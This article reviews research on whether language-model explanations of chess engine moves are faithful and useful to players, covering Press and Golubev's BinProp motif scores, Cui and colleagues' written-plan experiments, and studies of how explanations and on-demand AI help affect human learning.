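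For correctly sorted news articles, the small, medium and large versions of Google's Gemma-2 scored 55%, 96% and 74%, and Mistral-7B scored 87%. On legal documents, the three Gemma models scored between 53% and 59%, and Mistral scored 95%. All four models are from 2024. Their explanations were readable in both tasks, but the proportion of real reasons in them varied widely, and the largest model didn't do best.

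The study also uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If the explanation mentions Ingmar Bergman, the researchers check whether they can find "Ingmar Bergman" in the model's activations. For the largest Gemma model, they found the person or thing named in the explanation in 69% of its correct answers. Like a concept probe, this check only detects the concept, so the model may represent Bergman without using that representation to reach the answer.

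The score also doesn't penalize omissions. In the example with five contributions, a comment that named only the +10 would receive a perfect score, because everything it mentions did affect the choice. A complete test would also have to measure coverage, such as the share of the 120 points that the comment mentions.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

Most of the evidence suggests that a writer can be fluent without making things up. GPT-4o's comments became more correct and slightly more fluent when it received better information, and chess tools reduced errors in every model that Hebbar and colleagues tried them with. The false statements mostly came when a writer added chess content that nobody had supplied or checked. But these studies measured correctness, not faithfulness, and a writer can add reasons that are true of the position but played no part in the program's choice of move.

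A program that has an exact list of contributions can prevent both kinds of addition by giving a language model the list, letting it write freely, and then checking every claim in the text against the entries. If the list contains +60 for king safety and −20 for pawns, "White's king becomes much safer, which is worth the weaker pawns" passes, because 60 is more than 20. "White's king becomes much safer because the knight guards g2" fails unless the evaluator has a term for that knight. The second sentence is more informative than the first, though no more fluent, and many readers would prefer it.

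Faithfulness therefore conflicts with insight, not fluency. Readers want causes, plans and threats, which an evaluator's list often leaves out. In the study by Zang and colleagues, templates were more accurate than the neural commentator but offered less insight. To answer questions the list doesn't cover, a program has to bring in knowledge from elsewhere. It can still keep that knowledge separate from the engine's reasons, for instance by writing that the engine preferred the move for its king safety and adding, as a separate observation, that the knight guards g2.

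Some loss remains even then, because natural prose uses words that mean more than the numbers behind them. "White has the initiative" implies that Black has to answer threats, while the evaluator may only have counted attacked squares. Defining one such term took a lot of work in the bad-bishop studies. A program could avoid these terms and still write grammatical sentences, but it would sound less like a chess player.

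When a program uses a neural evaluator, the list of reasons available for a comment is incomplete. Attributions and concept probes supply possible reasons, but both methods make errors, and a language model can word those reasons perfectly without making them more faithful. If the program has only a score and a principal variation, a faithful comment can say only that the engine rates this move 0.6 pawns higher and predicts these replies, which is fluent but doesn't explain much.

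## Do the explanations hold in other positions and help people play?

Chess teachers don't know what Stockfish computes, yet students learn from their explanations. A program's comment could be useful in the same way, even if nobody can trace it to the engine's evaluation. Two studies from 2026 test this kind of usefulness. Press and Golubev check whether a stated reason also separates good continuations from bad ones in positions that weren't used to choose it. Cui and colleagues give players a written plan and measure how well they then play.

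### Testing a reason on new positions

Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about a pawn and an alternative loses it. Stockfish plays on from each move along several plausible lines. The quiet positions it reaches after the best move, with the advantage intact, are the positives, and those after the alternative are the negatives. Both sets are 8 to 26 half-moves further on, so a reason can concern something that appears only later in the game.

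The reason is a motif, a short program that returns True or False for any position. It should return True for the positives and False for the negatives. Press and Golubev show a language model four positions of each kind, then test the motif on eight more of each.

In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the negatives, but it hardly explains who is better. Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle. To catch them, they add eight nearby negatives, which follow a good line almost to the end, until the side with the advantage plays a weaker move and loses it. Black's pawn is still on d6 in these positions, so the motif returns True where it should return False.

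A motif's score is the lowest of its three success rates. If it is right about 7 of the 8 positives, 6 of the 8 negatives and 2 of the 8 nearby negatives, it scores 2/8, or 0.25. A motif that is true of every position scores 0.

### How BinProp finds its motifs

BinProp, the method that Press and Golubev propose, builds a collection of motifs before it looks at any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from games between strong Lichess players. In half of them the side to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and in the other half it is behind by as much. A language model proposes a motif, and BinProp calculates

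Δ = share of winning positions where the motif holds − share of losing positions where it holds

The motif "The side to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, a difference (Δ) of 0.56. A motif enters the collection only if its Δ is above 0.01.

A new motif must also differ from the existing ones. BinProp rejects it if more than 70% of the winning positions where it holds also satisfy an existing motif, unless the new motif has the larger Δ and can replace the old one. One proposal described a surplus of pieces other than pawns. It held in 10,870 winning positions, and in all of them the side to move was also ahead in material. Its Δ was only 0.097, so BinProp rejected it. The language model receives the result, with examples of positions where the motif failed, and proposes another. This continues for 100 rounds.

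One motif from Anthropic's model Opus 5 detects a bad minor piece, such as a bishop stuck behind its own blocked pawns. The bad-bishop studies required experts to agree with the program's verdicts, whereas BinProp requires only that the motif occur more often in winning positions, whether or not a player would use the same word for it.

To explain a move, BinProp tests every motif in the collection on the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and returns the top three. With Opus 5's figures, a material lead (Δ = 0.484) with a fit of 0.5 scores 0.242, while the bad minor piece (Δ = 0.080) scores at most 0.080. The ranking therefore favors general advantages over the specific feature that sets the two moves apart.

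Press and Golubev's tests suggest that this formula adds little. For four of the language models, choosing at random among the motifs that fit reasonably well scored about as high as using the formula. Checking the fit made far more difference. When they ranked Qwen3.5's motifs by Δ alone, the model scored 0.178 with the check and 0.016 without it.

BinProp words the explanation last. It records which facts on the board made the motif true, fills in sentence templates with them, and has a language model rewrite the result. A separate program checks the pieces and squares mentioned in the rewrite. The score rates only the motif, so a clumsy or misleading rewrite wouldn't lower it.

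### Scores in four games

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with direct prompting, in which the same language model writes three motifs after seeing only the eight positions. Each table cell shows the average score with direct prompting first, then with BinProp.

| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 → 0.296 | 0.159 → 0.314 | 0.355 → 0.241 | 0.269 → 0.327 |
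| Opus 5 | 0.049 → 0.291 | 0.190 → 0.301 | 0.425 → 0.483 | 0.300 → 0.327 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 → 0.254 | 0.181 → 0.303 | 0.371 → 0.497 | 0.297 → 0.313 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 → 0.233 | 0.141 → 0.299 | 0.359 → 0.506 | 0.231 → 0.336 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 → 0.216 | 0.141 → 0.274 | 0.415 → 0.528 | 0.253 → 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 → 0.214 | 0.051 → 0.149 | 0.130 → 0.352 | 0.086 → 0.293 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 → 0.205 | 0.245 → 0.300 | 0.393 → 0.502 | 0.275 → 0.329 |
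| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 → 0.174 | 0.109 → 0.264 | 0.378 → 0.401 | 0.204 → 0.233 |

BinProp improved 31 of the 32 results. The exception was Fable 5, the strongest model in chess, which did worse in draughts with BinProp than without it. The draughts collection had only 8,000 winning and 8,000 losing positions to learn from, but the other seven models improved with the same data. In chess, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.220 to 0.311 for Fable 5 and from −0.004 to 0.088 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek may not have gained at all.

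Without BinProp, the models mostly described the specific position they were given. One of Fable 5's motifs checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, and one of GPT-5.5's checked for white bishops on c1 and g2. Both were true of every nearby negative and scored 0. There were exceptions, such as a GPT-5.5 motif that required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king, which scored 0.875.

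Press and Golubev also tested the concept-guided commentary of Kim and colleagues, which builds on concept probes in Leela's network. Fable 5 wrote the comments and then converted their claims into motifs. The comments scored 0.051, slightly above direct prompting. For a knight move to e4 in a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov, the commentary cited the centralized knight, while BinProp combined equal material, king safety and attacking pressure. The comparison is a little unfair to the commentary, because it wasn't written to serve as a yes-or-no rule and a comment scored 0 if its conversion failed.

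### How good is a score of 0.3?

The improvements are large, but the scores are low. On average, a chess motif from Fable 5 was right about only 2.4 of the eight positions in its weakest group. A program that flipped a coin for every position would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of its three results would average 0.35, or 2.8 positions out of eight. That is higher than any chess, Go or shogi figure in the table.

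Real motifs score lower than a coin flip because they tend to give similar positions the same answer. A nearby negative differs from a good line only in its last two half-moves, and in chess neither of these can be a capture or a promotion. A motif about material therefore can't distinguish the two, however important material is in general. A coin flip uses no chess knowledge, but it doesn't systematically fail on all eight positions. So a higher score doesn't by itself prove that an explanation is better, since a motif could score higher just by giving less uniform answers.

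Another of Press and Golubev's experiments gives better evidence that the score reflects chess knowledge. They drew many sets of ten motifs from their four best collections and turned each set into an evaluator with one weight per motif, much like Shannon's formula. They then used each evaluator to judge which of two continuations was better. Evaluators built from sets with higher average scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

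To calculate what perfect selection could achieve, they also used the test answers to pick the best motif from all eight models for each position, which raised BinProp's score to 0.660. They take this as a sign that better selection could help. But with up to 24 motifs to choose from, the best of 24 coin-flipping programs, chosen with the same hindsight, would average about 0.6.

Press and Golubev acknowledge that even a perfect score would not show that a motif was the engine's reason for a move. They apply BinProp to move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a famous move that hardly any human would have played. They find three motifs that hold after AlphaGo's move but not after three alternatives. Because the continuations and scores come from a different program, KataGo, the motifs describe what the move achieves, not why AlphaGo chose it.

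### Which explanations did chess masters prefer?

Fifteen titled players judged the chess explanations. Each question showed two positions and two unlabeled explanations in random order. Both explanations came from the same language model, one with BinProp and one without. The players chose which explanation better showed why one position was better for White or Black. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

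| Questions included | Choices | BinProp preferred | Higher-scoring explanation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

Every interval for BinProp extends below 50%, so the masters may have had no real preference for it. The evidence that they preferred higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger, but only on the questions where they agreed with one another. Counting only those questions also makes any preference look larger, because leaving out the divided votes pushes the percentages away from 50%.

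Two masters who saw the same question chose the same explanation 63% of the time. If each had picked BinProp at random on 60% of the questions, they would have agreed 52% of the time. This suggests that the masters shared opinions about particular explanations, but only somewhat. A score that predicted one master's choices perfectly would often be wrong about another's, and programs with thresholds fitted to experts have the same problem.

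The masters judged how well an explanation accounted for an advantage they could already see. They didn't have to use the explanation to find a move.

### From a tree of moves to a written plan

Cui and colleagues' program turns a chess puzzle into a short plan for the player. It uses Stockfish to find the solver's best move, considers up to three strong replies by the opponent, finds the best answer to each, and continues to the end of the puzzle. A language model then turns the resulting small tree of moves into the plan.

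In one puzzle, Black is in check and has to capture a rook on d6 with the king. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plan that covers three White replies. If White exchanges queens on b6, Black recaptures with the a-pawn. If White takes a knight on c6 with the bishop, Black takes White's queen on b7. If White gives check with a knight on e8, Black takes the knight with a rook. A comment on the principal variation would contain far less. o3 called the captured rook a knight, but a reader who followed the plan would still play every move correctly.

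To test a plan, Cui and colleagues give it to a player and look for the replies that the player handles worst:

1. The player makes a move.
2. The program selects up to three strong replies.
3. The player answers each of them, and Stockfish scores the resulting positions.
4. Play continues from the position that is worst for the player, until the puzzle ends.

A player who has memorized only the main line will do badly on this test. The final score is the winning chance in the last position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

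### Prose, raw data and concept words

Two language models, the fairly strong o3 and the much weaker gpt-oss-120b, played 100 Lichess puzzles this way. The table shows their average scores with different kinds of help. The concept words are labels such as "fork" that Lichess attaches to its puzzles.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept words | 0.611 | 0.320 |
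| A plan that o3 wrote from the concept words | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A plan that o3 wrote from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same plan after o3 revised it | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree as raw data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own moves | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The plans helped both players a great deal. The raw tree helped slightly more than o3's first drafts, and Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words usually loses some of it. But gpt-oss-120b's scores of 0.602 and 0.580 differ by no more than the normal variation between runs, and after revision o3's plans were at least as good as the raw tree. The loss therefore depends on which model writes the plan. When gpt-oss-120b revised its own plans, they got worse, and o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, gpt-oss-120b wrote in its revised plan that Black's position was essentially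 lost, although Black is winning.

Prose also grows more slowly than the tree. The tree gets long quickly as it covers more replies, and with six replies to each move, some trees were too long for o3 to read. When the tree for the rook puzzle grew from 3 moves to 11, the prose plan only about doubled in length.

Concept words alone didn't help o3. They did help the weaker model, which improved more when o3 turned them into a plan. Cui and colleagues found that this was partly because o3 had added its own moves, which weren't always right. In the rook puzzle, o3 and gpt-oss-120b both recommended captures with the queen, which are illegal because they leave Black in check. Giving o3 both the tree and the concept words didn't improve its plans, because it tended to add the concepts to the list of moves instead of using them to shorten the list.

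In Xiangqi (Chinese chess), o3's score rose from 0.083 to 0.388 when given a plan and to 0.453 when given the raw tree, while perfect play would have scored 0.651. Even when given the correct moves, o3 often played others.

### Thirty students and a children's chess book

Language models may not benefit from the same plans as people, so Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students to solve 30 puzzles from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student had no help on ten puzzles, the book's solution on ten and a plan by o3 on ten. The kind of help given for each puzzle varied between students. Perfect play would have scored 0.722.

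| Replies the student faced | No help | Book's solution | o3's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| The worst of up to three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

The book's solutions and o3's plans both helped, but against the most troublesome replies the solutions closed only a third of the gap to perfect play, and the plans about a quarter. This is surprisingly little for a student who has the solution on the screen. The scores may be too high, because the test stopped at a student's first departure from the best line, so later mistakes didn't count.

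The 30 students' scores typically differed from the average by about 0.13, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between the book and o3 could easily be chance. When o3 itself played these puzzles against several replies, it did better with its own plans than with the book's solutions (0.619 against 0.588). A researcher who tested explanations only on language models might therefore choose the wrong ones for people.

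The book's explanations and o3's plans differ a lot in style. For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that giving up the queen on d5 wins a piece, because a knight fork wins the queen back. The plan by o3 lists three replies and an answer to each. It also mentions a black pawn on d5, where there is a knight. Cui and colleagues warn that such errors can confuse players and lead them to a wrong move.

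### A general reason or a usable plan?

Press and Golubev ran a version of Cui and colleagues' method through their own test, with Fable 5 as the writer. The resulting plans scored 0.024, or 0.028 when the model was also given the eight example positions. Plans with such low scores can still be good for a particular position. "Take the rook with the king, and answer the bishop's capture by taking the queen" is exactly what Black needs to know in one position, but it is meaningless in almost any other.

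Nobody has yet tested whether giving players BinProp's motifs helps them play. The results for concept words suggest that the motifs might help weak players a little and strong players hardly at all. A sentence such as "White has more pieces near Black's king" describes a goal, but several moves might achieve it and most of them could be bad. The sentence can still be a good answer for a reader who already knows the move and wants to know why it is good.

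The sentence from the children's book names both the moves, so the reader can play them, and the fork, which the reader may recognize in another game. Neither test gives credit for this combination. Press and Golubev's score doesn't count the moves, and a student in Cui and colleagues' experiment could follow the moves without understanding the fork. Both tests also fail to measure omissions, which ACT-Eval does by counting how many of the experts' ideas a comment covers.

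### Do players learn anything that lasts?

The students in Cui and colleagues' experiment could see the plan throughout the puzzle, and the masters only compared texts. Players show they have learned only if they improve in new positions after the explanations are gone. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did improve in new positions, but they had learned from moves, not words.

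Das and Chernova tested verbal explanations in a controlled experiment. For three days, 60 players who knew the rules but weren't experts played short endgames against Stockfish. Each day they played three test games without help, three training games, and three more test games. No position appeared twice. In training, one group had no help and another saw the best move highlighted. A third also read a reason from Stockfish's hand-built evaluator. The fourth read reasons from the same evaluator plus the expert's additions, which point out captures, checks and checkmates.

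The fourth group won significantly more test games than the group without help and the group with highlighted moves. The groups given only highlighted moves or the evaluator's own reasons didn't do significantly better than the group without help. This is the best evidence so far that a program's stated reasons can teach people something about a board game, though the reasons that worked included some that the evaluator didn't use. The third and fourth groups didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't prove that the additions caused the improvement. All the endgames also started from positions that the player could win in fewer than five moves, where a reminder to look for checkmate is unusually useful.

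Explanations can also make people play worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so that players wouldn't recognize it. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers translated them into text and pictures. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. Under the two-move rule, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. To win in three moves, the player first makes one pair and then reaches a position where the two-move rule applies.

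Some players studied example positions with these explanations, and others studied similar positions with only the correct answers. All of them then solved new versions of the positions without help. The main analysis covers 58 people whose initial results were average. On two-move wins, those who had read the explanations did better than the others (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, they did worse than they had before reading the explanations (p = 0.005). Earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues conclude that a rule helps only if people can absorb it and it saves them more thinking than it requires.

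This is a problem for BinProp because its test tends to favor complicated motifs. In the two highest-scoring chess collections, 76% of the motifs combined at least two chess concepts, compared with 32% in the two lowest-scoring ones. One of Fable 5's motifs holds if the side to move has at least one of six advantages and meets several conditions on safety and material. BinProp's sentences mention only the facts that applied on the board, which makes them easier to read. But a student who remembers only those facts has learned a simpler rule than the one BinProp tested.

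The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week experiment that Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran with over 200 chess students. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all the students received an alert when a position had an important best move. If they missed it, the program showed them the move afterwards and explained why it mattered. Half the students could also press a button at any time to see the move, the idea behind it and a continuation.

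In tests without help, the students with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Those with the button also played 24% fewer training games. They pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew it was bad for their learning. Most of the harm came from positions they could have solved with some effort. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference was still there weeks after training ended.

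Both groups read explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the words contributed. The students also had lessons with their usual coaches, and some of the 64% would probably have come from 12 weeks of practice alone. An experiment outside games better isolates the effect of explanations. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), 251 people received feedback with explanations, minimal feedback, or a recommended answer with an explanation. The first group learned the most, with a normalized gain of 0.325. The gain was 0.189 with minimal feedback and 0.206 with a recommended answer and explanation, which was not significantly better than minimal feedback.

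Players who can choose when to get explanations don't seem to ask for them when they would help most. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Feedback on failures was associated with better results later and feedback on successes with worse ones, but players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. Because players chose when to ask, other differences between them could explain part of this pattern.
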